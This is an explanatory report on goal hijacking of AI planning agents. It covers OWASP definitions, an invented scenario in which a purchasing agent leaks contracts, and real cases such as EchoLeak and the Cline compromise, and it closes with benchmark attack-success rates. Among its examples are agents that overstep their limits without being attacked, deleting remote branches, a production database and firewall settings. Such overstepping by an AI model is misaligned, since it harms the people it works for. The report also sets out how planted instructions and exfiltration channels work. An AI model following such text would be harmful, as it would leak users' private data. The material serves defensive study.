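# Goal hijacking of planning agents: permissions, policies, action scoring and approval

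## What goal hijacking is, and how a planning agent works

A planning agent is a language model that turns a goal into steps, carries them out with tools, and revises the plan after each result. People use such agents to sort email, repair software and search through files. Goal hijacking happens when someone with no authority to set the agent's goal changes what it is trying to achieve. In a typical example, a user asks an agent to summarise an email thread, and an outsider has hidden instructions in one of the messages. The agent follows them and sends earlier emails and attachments out of the organisation, without the user clicking on anything or making a mistake.

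An email assistant opens mailboxes, reads attachments and sends messages every day, so the failure is hard to spot from any one step. Following an agent through a task that goes well helps show how the failure happens.

### The agent loop

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that takes in information from its environment, maintains state over several turns, makes and executes plans, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on such systems, adds to its definition that the agent uses the outcome of each action to decide on the next one.

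*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a goal and a plan. The user's goal is for the agent to summarise the most recent email from Alice and draft a reply. The model writes a plan with three steps: find the email, summarise the key points, and draft a polite reply. The paper writes a step as e = (a, I, O), where a is the action, I its input and O its output, and a plan as a sequence of steps (e₁, …, e_T). In the first step, the action is fetching mail, the input is Alice's name and the number of messages wanted, and the output is the email.

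To carry out the step, the model produces a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function with certain arguments. Ordinary software around the model reads the request, runs the function and returns the result to the model as more text, so the model never accesses the mailbox directly. The model then uses the result to decide what to do next. If Alice has written that the figures are in an attached spreadsheet, the model may add a step to the plan for opening it. The loop of plan, tool call, result and revised plan continues until the task is done.

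An agent could in principle write its plan once, from the user's request alone, and never revise it. Text that it read later could not change the sequence of steps. Xiang and colleagues argue that this is too brittle for general use, because a missing software component or an outdated interface is enough to break a fixed plan, and because nobody debugging a program can list in advance which files and logs they will need to open. But if the agent revises its plan based on the results of its steps, anyone who wrote text that appears in those results can change the plan too. Xiang and colleagues regard telling benign changes of plan from malicious ones as the central research problem.

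### One stream of text, one set of access rights

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes agent hijacking as the latest form of an old computer security problem, in which a system fails to keep trusted instructions clearly separate from untrusted data. Today's agents generally combine the two into a single input, so when the mail server returns Alice's email, the model receives it in the same text as the developer's instructions and the user's request. Developers can mark where each part begins, but the model still has to work out which sentences are instructions and which are data.

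Untrusted content is any text the agent reads that someone other than the user or operator could have written. It includes web pages, incoming mail, shared documents and the output of other agents. John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads work on agent security at OWASP, a software security organisation, explains in the slide deck *Agentic Security* (2026) that agents interpret text as intent, so a short planted instruction can overturn a whole plan.

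The agent's access is also part of the problem. An agent that works for a user normally acts with that user's rights, so if the user can open the payroll folder, the agent can too. The outsider who wrote the email can't open the folder, but can get its contents through the agent. Sotiropoulos notes that in EchoLeak, an exploit against Microsoft's Copilot assistant, the assistant leaked data using the victim's own permissions. Checking only which account made the request will not detect this kind of attack.

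Checking each action separately may not help much either. Chu observes that a combination of authorised actions can cause harm in these systems even when no single action is harmful. The agent is allowed to read the contract and to send email, but these permissions don't specify whether it may send that contract to a particular address.

### How OWASP defines it

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is best known for its ranked lists of software risks. In December 2025, its GenAI Security Project published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with entries numbered ASI01 to ASI10. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 contributors, and the list's review board included people from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. The list reflects a consensus among practitioners about which risks matter. It is useful for standardizing terms but does not measure how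 common each risk is.

The first entry, ASI01, is Agent Goal Hijack. Sotiropoulos says it happens when an agent "gets steered toward someone else's objectives". A summary slide in the same deck, marked as a release candidate, describes how attackers manipulate an agent's natural-language input to alter its intended goals, which lets them steal data, manipulate outputs or take over workflows. The email thread at the start of this section is the deck's worked example, a variant of EchoLeak. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), the post that launched the list, also uses EchoLeak to illustrate the entry.

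OWASP does not always call this goal hijacking. Its press release uses "Agent Behavior Hijacking", and one slide in the deck uses "Agent Behavior Hijack". Goal hijacking and behaviour hijacking would cover different attacks, since an attacker can change an agent's behaviour without changing its goal, for instance by feeding it a false figure.

Other definitions also differ in breadth. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) limits the term to cases where an adversary redirects the agent from its intended objective toward one that is attacker-controlled or unintended. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, applies ASI01 more widely, to any case in which attacker-supplied content redirects the agent's "objective, decisions, or action path". The wider rule suits a catalogue that people search by mechanism and that lets one incident carry several codes.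 It is too broad for deciding whether a goal was hijacked, because it includes cases where only the agent's decisions or actions were redirected.

The definition at the start of this section follows OWASP's phrase "someone else's objectives" and specifies that "someone else" means a person without authority to set the goal. A user who changes the goal halfway through a task is therefore not hijacking the agent.

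*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) turns ASI01 into a test that an investigator can apply to the record of an agent's run. The investigator starts from the goal the agent was pursuing and traces its origins backward and its effects forward. The case counts as a hijack under these conditions:

1. The goal departs from the user's original request, or widens it.
2. The change traces back to untrusted outside input, poisoned memory or an unauthenticated message from another agent.
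3. The agent's later decisions and actions follow from the changed goal.

The third condition excludes an agent that reads a planted instruction but doesn't act on it. The first is probably the hardest to apply, because somebody has to judge what the original request covered. A further difficulty is that a hijacked agent can still appear to reason normally, according to *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a study of one widely extensible agent.

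### What goal hijacking is not

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in untrusted content so that an agent reading it will follow them. It is a way to deliver an attack, and goal hijacking is one possible result. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's operation into initialisation, input, inference, decision and execution, and places indirect prompt injection at the input stage and goal hijacking at the decision stage. An injection can fail because the agent ignores it, or do damage without changing the agent's goal. In OWASP's example of tool misuse (ASI02), an attacker's input leads an agent with a clean-up task to treat valid records as old and delete them. The agent's goal is still to clean up, but it is wrong about which records are old. A hijack can also arrive through a poisoned memory or a malicious plugin.

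Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its developer's safety rules. The attacker is usually the user, who sets the goal and wants it carried out. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists jailbreaks under the aim of bypassing safety, separately from stealing data and from exploiting the agent's privileges. A model that refuses every jailbreak could still email a spreadsheet to the wrong person, because emailing a spreadsheet breaks no general safety rule.

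The older computer-security term "confused deputy" describes a program that is tricked into misusing its authority by someone who lacks that authority. A hijacked agent that leaks files is a confused deputy, since it does for the attacker what the attacker could not do directly. But either problem can occur without the other. In OWASP's example for identity and privilege abuse (ASI03), a powerful access token for GitHub, the code-hosting service, leaks from one agent to a less privileged one, and an attacker's request to the second agent is enough to make a private repository public. The fault lies in the agent's authority, and it would exist even if handling such requests were the agent's job. Deng and colleagues demonstrate the reverse case, in which a web page caused their OpenClaw agent to output a string chosen by the attacker instead of doing the user's task. This replaced the agent's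 goal without using any special access.

Agents also do dangerous things when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a safety feature in the company's coding agent, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The first is overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the goal and tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happened to find. The second is an honest mistake about consequences, such as assuming a shared resource is only for testing. The third is prompt injection, the only one that involves an outside attacker. The fourth is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice at the time, though it tests for it before each release.

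On this list, only prompt injection produces goal hijacking. Overeager or mistaken agents are still working for the user. A misaligned model has the wrong goal, but no outsider gave it that goal.

The OWASP entry closest to misalignment is ASI10, Rogue Agents, which is a looser category. Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrate it with a coding agent at the software company Replit that deleted a production database. According to Sotiropoulos, the agent had hallucinated a maintenance task for itself. This could equally be classed as a mistake or as overeagerness, and the cause is often hard to establish from the outside. The same slides list repeated injections as one way an agent turns rogue, so ASI10 also overlaps with ASI01.

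### Three hard cases

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's contract, and a document the agent retrieves presents sending the contract to an outside address as a normal part of the procedure. The agent sends the contract and then writes a good summary. This is goal hijacking because the document's author has added a goal that the user never set, even though the original goal remains. Widening a task meets the first audit condition just as replacing it does.

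Xiang and colleagues describe a harder case, in which untrusted content leads a coding agent to install a package that looks relevant to the task but is malicious. The agent is still trying to repair the software, and repairs often do require new packages. Under the strict definition, this is not goal hijacking, because the attacker deceived the agent about the means without changing its goal. Under the incident registry's wider rule, the case would still get an ASI01 code, because the attacker redirected the agent's path. Xiang and colleagues note that people make the same mistake when they follow troubleshooting advice from the internet without checking it. They think deciding such cases may require human judgement or an organisation's own policy, because signals inside the system are a poor guide. If the package had been safe, neither definition would count the case as a hijack, even though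 the idea of installing it came from untrusted content.

Under the definition used here, an agent's goal can be hijacked without an attacker. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the morning's email. One message is from a colleague asking for the latest budget figures, and the agent finds the figures and sends them. The request was reasonable, and the user might well have agreed to it. But the colleague had no authority to set the agent's goal, so this counts as a hijack. OWASP's wording suggests that it doesn't, because it refers to attackers and the colleague is not one.

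The authority test is better because an agent can't reliably tell a sincere request from the same words sent from a stolen account. Anthropic's rule for its action checker leads to the same answer. Under that rule, the user's prompt establishes what is authorised, and anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If the user had asked the agent to deal with whatever the colleague needed, the request would fall within the task. An agent that only reported the request in its summary would have correctly treated the email as information.

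In the third case, the agent widens its task with no attacker present. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code repository. The agent listed the remote branches, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the local copies. Deng and colleagues report a worse outcome, in which an agent given a basic diagnostic request changed firewall settings and stopped services until the system became unreachable, though each tool call looked justifiable when the agent made it.

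Neither of these is goal hijacking. The first and third audit conditions hold, because the task grew and the later actions followed from that growth. But the second condition fails, because the backward trace leads to the user's own words and the agent's reading of them. Deng and colleagues discuss this kind of drift under the same heading as goal hijacking, and it can do as much damage, but the remedies differ. Screening incoming text for planted instructions would not have prevented the branches from being deleted, whereas a check on the delete command could have, whatever the cause.

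### Where the four controls act

Some defences apply to what the agent reads. Anthropic's coding agent, for example, has a probe that scans tool results for signs of injection before the model receives them. The four controls below apply later, after the agent has chosen an action and before that action takes effect.

- **Restricted permissions** limit what the agent is technically able to read or do; the operator sets them before the loop starts, and they take effect when a tool call reaches the file store or mail server.
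- **Enforced policies** are rules about which actions and data flows are acceptable in which circumstances, and a reference monitor, a component outside the model, checks every tool call against them before it runs.
- **Action scores** estimate whether a planned action is harmful, off task or unauthorised, once the agent has proposed the action and before anything executes it.
- **Human approval** stops the loop at a checkpoint until a person agrees, either to the plan before the agent starts on it or to a single tool call.

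## How a plausible goal leads an agent to leak confidential material

The following example is invented, and later sections reuse it. It traces a leak stage by stage in a task that the agent still completes for its user.

### The purchasing agent

A company needs new handheld scanners for its warehouse. A purchasing employee has quotes from three suppliers and asks a planning agent to compare them and recommend one. The agent uses the employee's account. It can open the folder of quotes, search the company's archive of contracts, write documents, and fill in forms on suppliers' websites, for instance to ask about a delivery date.

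In the third quote, the supplier writes that it must check whether the scanners will work with the buyer's present equipment. It asks the buyer to collect its existing equipment contracts and submit them to the supplier's portal for this check. The request is in ordinary type under an ordinary heading, and the employee hasn't read that far.

The agent starts by reading all three quotes, which puts the text of the third quote in the model's input alongside the employee's request.

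The agent then accepts the compatibility check as a substep. It had planned to read the quotes, compare prices and terms, and write a recommendation. It now also plans to complete the third supplier's check, since a quote with a missing step is hard to compare with the others. The hijack happens at this point, before anything has left the company, because someone outside has widened the agent's goal beyond the employee's request.

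The agent next searches the archive for equipment contracts and opens four. Two of them are with the supplier's competitors and contain negotiated prices. The employee's access rights cover all four.

The agent condenses the four contracts into a single page that lists each product with its price, discount and end date. This is a common use of language models. The summary may leave out the word "confidential" even if it is printed on every page of the contracts, so a filter that looks for that word or for copies of the original files would probably miss the summary.

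The agent submits the page to the supplier's portal, then compares the quotes and writes a sensible recommendation. The employee is satisfied, but the supplier now knows what its competitors charge and can set its price just below theirs.

*Un fișier-capcană poate determina agenții AI să divulge datele firmei*, a Romanian news article in Financiarul, describes a very similar hypothetical case in which a supplier's file presents a search of the contract archive as a compatibility check. The article points out that an agent with access only to the uploaded quotes would have no contracts to collect.

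The supplier in the example may be dishonest, or someone else may have altered its quote. The supplier may also really run such a check and ask for more than it needs. In all three cases, the contract terms leave the company, and the authority test in the previous section counts this as a hijack.

### What a log would record

Suppose the company keeps a log of what the agent does. The entries might look like this:

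| Stage | Log entry | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The employee's account opened three files in the quotes folder | The task is to compare these files |
| Acceptance | The agent added an item to its plan (many logs would have no entry here) | Agents revise their plans as they learn more |
| Retrieval | The employee's account searched the contract archive and opened four contracts | Buyers look at old contracts before they sign new ones |
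| Summarising | The agent created a one-page document | The employee asked for a written comparison |
| Sending | The agent submitted a form to a supplier's portal | The company is negotiating with this supplier |

A reviewer looking at any one of these rows would have little reason to stop the agent. Someone who read the whole sequence might notice that the agent searched the archive and then submitted something to an outside party. But an agent doing legitimate work can produce the same sequence, for example when the employee wants to tell a supplier when the current contract ends.

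To tell the two apart, the reviewer would need to know which text led the agent to add the item to its plan and which files it used to write the page it submitted. A log of tool calls often includes neither. If the log kept the full text of the submission, a reviewer could find the competitors' prices by reading it, but would recognize the leak only if they knew that nobody had agreed to share those prices.

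Some leaks may not appear in the company's records. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a demonstrated attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT Deep Research agent while it was connected to a Gmail account. An email caused the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and send it out. The request that sent the data came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the monitoring software on company machines could miss it. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in all of their repeated controlled tests.

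### The argument, premise by premise

The purchasing example is one case of a more general argument:

1. Text can be relevant to a task even though its author has no authority over the task.
2. An agent that revises its plan in light of what it reads may treat relevance as a good enough reason to add a step.
3. Retrieving confidential material is a legitimate action for the agent, because the user's work requires it.
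4. Sending information to outsiders is a legitimate action for the same reason.
5. Retrieving confidential material and then sending it to an outsider can cause harm that neither action causes alone.

If all five hold, a check that asks only whether each action is relevant and permitted can pass every step of a leak.

Relevance and authority are easy to confuse because a supplier is the best source on some matters. The agent should accept what the supplier says about the price and the warranty. But the supplier has no authority over the buyer's archive, and the compatibility paragraph combines a fact about the supplier's procedure with an instruction about the buyer's files.

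Whether agents treat relevance as sufficient has to be tested, but Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a reason to expect that they sometimes will. Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that language models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, and that this same ability can lead them to confuse instructions with data, as described in the previous section. The outcome also varies between runs, so a model that ignored the supplier's paragraph once may follow it the next time.

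The claims about legitimate actions depend on how the company sets up its agent. An agent that only compares quotes does not need the contract archive, and if the company withholds access, the agent cannot retrieve the contracts to leak them. The argument applies most strongly to general assistants, which have broad access because their users want help with many tasks.

Sending the summary was never legitimate, because nobody authorised the agent to share these contracts with this supplier. But the same tool call can be described as "submit a form to a supplier", which is acceptable, or as "submit our other suppliers' prices to a supplier that competes with them", which is not. The argument therefore applies only to checks that rely on the shorter description. A check that also uses the form's contents, where they came from and who will receive them could still catch the leak.

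### Would a capable model notice?

Another objection is that a capable model would recognize the supplier's request as unusual. People rarely give a supplier their contracts with its rivals, and a model trained on a lot of business writing should have learned this. It might well prevent the leak by declining or by asking the employee first.

But the model may not have the information it needs to judge the request. Some buyers share details of existing agreements so that a new supplier can match the terms or avoid a technical conflict. Whether this company wants to do so depends on its policies, which may not appear in the agent's input. A model that refused every unusual request would refuse many legitimate ones.

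A model's capability can also help the attacker. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) says the abilities of the model behind Microsoft's Copilot also made it good at following an attacker's complex instructions. In its study of injections on the web, Google says that AI systems compromised in the past often could not carry out malicious actions reliably, and that today's more capable systems are more valuable targets.

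Willison is suspicious of products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, and writes that in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade". If a defence stops each of twenty independent attempts with probability 0.95, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An attacker who sends the same text twenty times would probably succeed less often than this, and one who learns from each failure would succeed more often.

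His figure is for detection products, however. If a defence stops 99.9% of attacks, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds falls to about 2%. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how often attacks on current models succeed, which the next section covers.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a combination of three capabilities that lets an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The purchasing agent has all three, because it can access the contract archive, reads suppliers' quotes, and can send data through the suppliers' portals.

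Users can assemble this combination without meaning to. Willison is particularly concerned about the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to language models, because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources. A single tool can also provide the whole combination. GitHub's tool could read both private repositories and public issues, which anyone can file, and could publish changes that contained what it had read.

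Are all three capabilities really necessary? It helps to take them away one at a time.

An agent without private data has nothing confidential to leak, although it can still do other damage if hijacked. Researchers at the security company Forcepoint found text on a live web page meant to make agents with payment access send $5,000 to the attacker, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Private data is also hard to remove completely. If the company cut off the purchasing agent's access to the archive, the agent would still have its conversation with the employee, which might include the budget.

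An agent can leak confidential material without any untrusted content. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, reports on a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It collected all the variables stored on the computer instead, and leaked live passwords. This was not goal hijacking, because no outsider had changed the assistant's goal. Goal hijacking requires untrusted content to carry the outsider's instruction to the model.

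The ability to communicate outside is the hardest of the three to define. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, including one that loads an image or shows the user a link to click. Other channels are less obvious. Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that attackers could get customer records out of Salesforce's Agentforce agents through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses.

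OpenAI ran ChatGPT's code in isolated containers without direct internet access, but containers belonging to different accounts could exchange data through a shared internal service. In a demonstration, Check Point Research used this to move a victim's Gmail data into an attacker's session, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*. OpenAI has since closed this path.

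An attack can also work through a person who acts on the assistant's output. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* includes two examples described by the security company Barracuda. In the first, hidden text in an invoice email led an AI assistant to state falsely in its summary that a vendor's payment details had changed. The attacker's aim was for an employee to read the summary and wire money to the attacker. An assistant could do this without any outward tools. In the second, poisoned documentation could lead a coding assistant to write a line that would leak credentials when somebody later ran the code.

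A leak through goal hijacking therefore requires all three capabilities, provided that "communicate outside" includes channels that nobody designed for that purpose. The agent must also follow the instruction. The Agents Rule of Two, covered in the section on permissions, turns a similar list into a design rule. Willison advises users to avoid combining the three capabilities at all. He notes that vendors have usually responded to reported attacks more narrowly, by closing the particular channel through which the data left.

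### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is the best documented case of this kind of attack on a widely used product. Researchers at Aim Security found the vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by retrieving material from their organisation. An outsider could send an employee an email, and Copilot would later include confidential data in a request that reached the outsider's server.

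Ravia, who led the research, writes that the attack could leak anything in the model's context, meaning all the text it was given to produce its answer. This included the entire chat history, details such as the names of the user and the organisation, and anything Copilot had fetched from the organisation's systems, which could include the mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats. A document's contents could leak only after Copilot had retrieved the document for some question.

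The label "zero-click" needs a similar qualification. The user did not have to click a link or accept anything, but the attack worked only if Copilot retrieved the email while answering a question. The threat model in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) therefore assumes a victim who uses Copilot at least occasionally. This requirement doesn't limit the attack much in practice. Aim's test email came up in response to questions on various topics, and Ravia writes that, as far as the team knows, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack.

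The attack also got past Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions, its filter for removing outside links from answers, and its restriction on where the Copilot page could load content from. Copilot normally cites the material it uses, but here it did not mention the email.

Ravia proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for this failure, in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In Ravia's terms, an email from outside the organisation has low privileges and should not be able to refer to the organisation's private data. Likewise, the supplier's quote should not be able to refer to the contract archive.

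The purchasing agent leaks the data through the tool call that submits its summary. Copilot, by contrast, could not send email on its own, and the data left when the user's software automatically loaded content that the answer pointed to. A control that inspected only the agent's tool calls would not have caught the data leaving this way.

Aim reported the problem to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft deployed a full fix on its own servers in May, and public disclosure followed on 11 June. Customers did not have to do anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Both ratings are for a network attack that requires no privileges or user interaction.

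Nobody has reported that an attacker used EchoLeak against a customer. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports no evidence of malicious use. Ravia goes further and writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. The weaker statement is safer because Microsoft is the main source for both and outsiders cannot inspect its records.

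EchoLeak was a demonstration on a real product. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft had fixed the flaw before the details became public, and there was no evidence of real attacks. They call it the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to take data from a production system, but that claim needs care because Willison lists 14 reports of data-stealing attacks on AI products between April 2023 and February 2025. Ravia claims more narrowly that earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at a malicious source or strictly limited what data could leave, and that EchoLeak did neither.

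### Injections on the public web

Google searched the public web for planted instructions and published the results in April 2026. It wanted to find out what attackers are attempting, since demonstrations show only what they could do. The search used Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots, each covering two to three billion web pages. Google first searched for phrases common in known injections, then used its Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage belonged on the page, and finally had people review the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because researchers and teachers quote injections when they write about them.

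Many of the genuine injections were harmless too. Some were pranks that changed an assistant's tone, and others helped assistants summarise a page properly. Website owners also used injections to promote their businesses or to keep AI agents away.

A small number were attempts at data theft, which Google judged unsophisticated. One of its examples was a website author's experiment. Google did not find significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025, and it concluded that attackers had not yet used that research at scale. Other pages contained commands to delete the files on a user's machine, but Google thought these commands were unlikely to succeed.

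Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the increase could amount to only a few cases. The scan counted planted text, so it doesn't show whether any agent followed the instructions.

Google acknowledges that its method could miss uncommon wording and that the archive leaves out most social media. Searching for known phrases finds crude injections most easily, which probably affects the finding about sophistication. The search would have missed the compatibility paragraph in the purchasing example. A web archive also doesn't contain private emails or supplier quotes, where an attacker would put text aimed at one company. The study is good evidence that crude attempts exist and are increasing, but weaker evidence that careful ones are rare.

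Google expected these attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, and later reports are consistent with that. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to use against AI agents. In October, Barracuda published an analysis of a phishing campaign whose emails contained hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant, but did not say how widespread the campaign was.

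### From demonstrations to incidents

The demonstration closest to the purchasing example involved Antigravity, Google's coding environment. In *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes how the security company PromptArmor planted instructions in an online integration guide. The agent collected credentials and code from the user's workspace and sent them out through a browser. A programmer would reasonably ask an agent to read an integration guide, just as a buyer would ask it to read a quote.

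Forcepoint and Barracuda found attempts by real attackers, including one to steal secret keys, but an attempt does not establish that anyone lost data. None of these reports, the latest from November 2026, confirms that a hijacked agent sent a victim's private documents to an outsider. Such leaks may still have happened, since victims may not notice them, for the reasons shown in the log, and those who do notice may not publish them.

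The closest case to a confirmed incident involved Cline, a popular AI coding tool. Its developers used an agent to sort reports on GitHub, and any GitHub user could trigger it by filing one. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an unknown person reportedly used prompt injection against this agent and a weakness in the build system to obtain credentials for publishing Cline's software. On 17 February 2026, someone used a publishing credential to release an unauthorised version, which installed another agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines without their consent.

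The strength of the evidence varies across this story. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* cites an official security advisory as evidence that an unauthorised party gained access to a publishing credential, and says the release was available for about eight hours. The link to prompt injection rests on the work of Adnan Khan, a security researcher who found the vulnerability in the sorting agent. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays a figure of about 4,000 downloads, which may differ from the number of machines.

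Cline described the added software as non-malicious and reported no evidence that user data had been exposed. If the reported chain of events is right, the leaked confidential material was the developer's own publishing credential, and the attacker's use of it affected users.

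## How hijacking is measured, and how often models give way

Confirmed leaks are too rare to show how often planning agents follow planted instructions, so most of the evidence comes from tests. Researchers give an agent an ordinary task in a simulated workplace, plant an instruction in something the agent will read, and check what it does. Results differ so much between tests that a success rate means little without a description of the attack.

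### AgentDojo and WASP

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that several later studies reuse. It simulates four workplaces: an office suite with email, calendar and file storage; a Slack messaging workspace; a travel agency; and an online bank. Each has its own data and tools to read or change that data.

A user task is something an employee might ask for, such as paying a bill. An attacker task is something an outsider wants, such as receiving a security code by email. For each user task, the designers wrote down the tool calls that solve it, so they know what the agent will read. They plant the attacker's text in the parts of that material that an outsider could realistically write, such as the body of an email.

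*AgentDojo* pairs every user task with every attacker task in the same workplace. The office suite has 40 user tasks and 6 attacker tasks, giving 240 cases. The first version had 629 cases across the four workplaces, and there are now over 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

Ordinary code determines the outcome by inspecting the data after the run, for instance by checking whether the agent sent the email. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge, because an injection that worked on the agent might also work on the judge.

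AgentDojo reports the task completion rate with and without an attack, and the attack success rate. The attack success rate can mislead on its own, because it would be zero for an agent that takes no actions.

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) is a similar test for agents that use a web browser. The agent works on copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site for software projects. The attacker can write only what an ordinary user could, such as a post or a comment, and can't alter the rest of the page. The 21 attacker tasks include leaking an access token and deleting a project.

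*WASP* measures separately whether an agent starts on the attacker's task and whether it finishes. In 2025, agents started in 16% to 86% of cases but finished in at most 17%. A later version of *WASP* calls this pattern "security by incompetence". An agent that has started on the attacker's task already meets the audit conditions for a hijack, so counting only finished attacks understates hijacking. Even by this stricter count, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports high rates, with undefended agents leaving the user's task in 36% to 61% of Reddit cases and 15% to 29% of GitLab cases.

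### What the tests leave out

Many planted instructions in these tests are obvious. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that WASP's default injections have conspicuous titles, and that an agent can finish one of the user tasks without reading the text that contains the injection. *ceLLMate* (2025) notes that newer models resist WASP's fixed attacks too well for the benchmark to be a hard test of defences. The supplier's compatibility check in the purchasing example is less obvious because it looks like part of the job.

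The tasks are also short compared with real work. An AgentDojo task takes at most 18 tool calls, and the agent starts each one afresh. Debenedetti and colleagues note that the test doesn't cover a user who gives an agent several tasks in one session, where an instruction planted during one task could take effect in a later one.

*StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer workflows and third-party instructions that help with the task. An agent that ignored every instruction in its tool results would be safe from injections but would do badly on these tasks. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* also uses long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The company claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider, though as a security vendor it has an interest in that result.

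Success rates also depend on the channel and the attacker's aim. In *LivePI* (2026), injections through group chat succeeded against every model tested, while injections through email succeeded 2% to 20% of the time. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections in documents that models use to write compliance paperwork, which is a simpler setting than an agent with tools. Injections succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in 10.7% of cases on average, but in only 2% of those that tried to extract data.

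### Current models against a fixed attack

In 2024, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in 47.7% of cases against GPT-4o, then one of the most capable models. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives current figures for 11 models whose weights anyone can download. The company tested them in its own agent software on cases based on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, without any prompt warning them about injections. Every attack used the same message, presented as coming from the user.

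| Model | Attack success, AgentDojo-based test | Attack success, AgentDyn-based test |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 1.2% | 4.6% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% | 17.0% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 10.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 38.6% |
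| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 45.4% |

Nemotron's low rates are partly misleading, because it completed only 22% of the AgentDyn-based tasks even without an attack. The agent software also affects the results, so Reflection AI cautions against comparing these rates with published AgentDojo scores. A one-paragraph prompt telling the agent to treat tool results as data reduced Inkling's rate on the AgentDojo-based test from 43.4% to 1.1%, although the attack in that test never changed.

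Other 2026 tests give higher averages. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that 19.6% of attacks on undefended agents succeeded when scored by a language model, and 15.4% when scored by a simpler automatic check.

For closed models, the main sources are the developers' own reports. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, gives a success rate of 3.7% for attacks on a browser agent without extra safeguards. The rate for the smaller Sonnet 5 was lower, at 0.93%. In October, OpenAI published a robustness score of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, 2.87% succeeded.

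### Attackers who adapt

A real attacker can change the attack text after a failure. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), attackers defeated most of the tested defences by adapting to them. NIST concluded from its early experiments that evaluations must adapt too, because red teams (people who attack a system to test it) keep finding weaknesses after developers have dealt with the known attacks.

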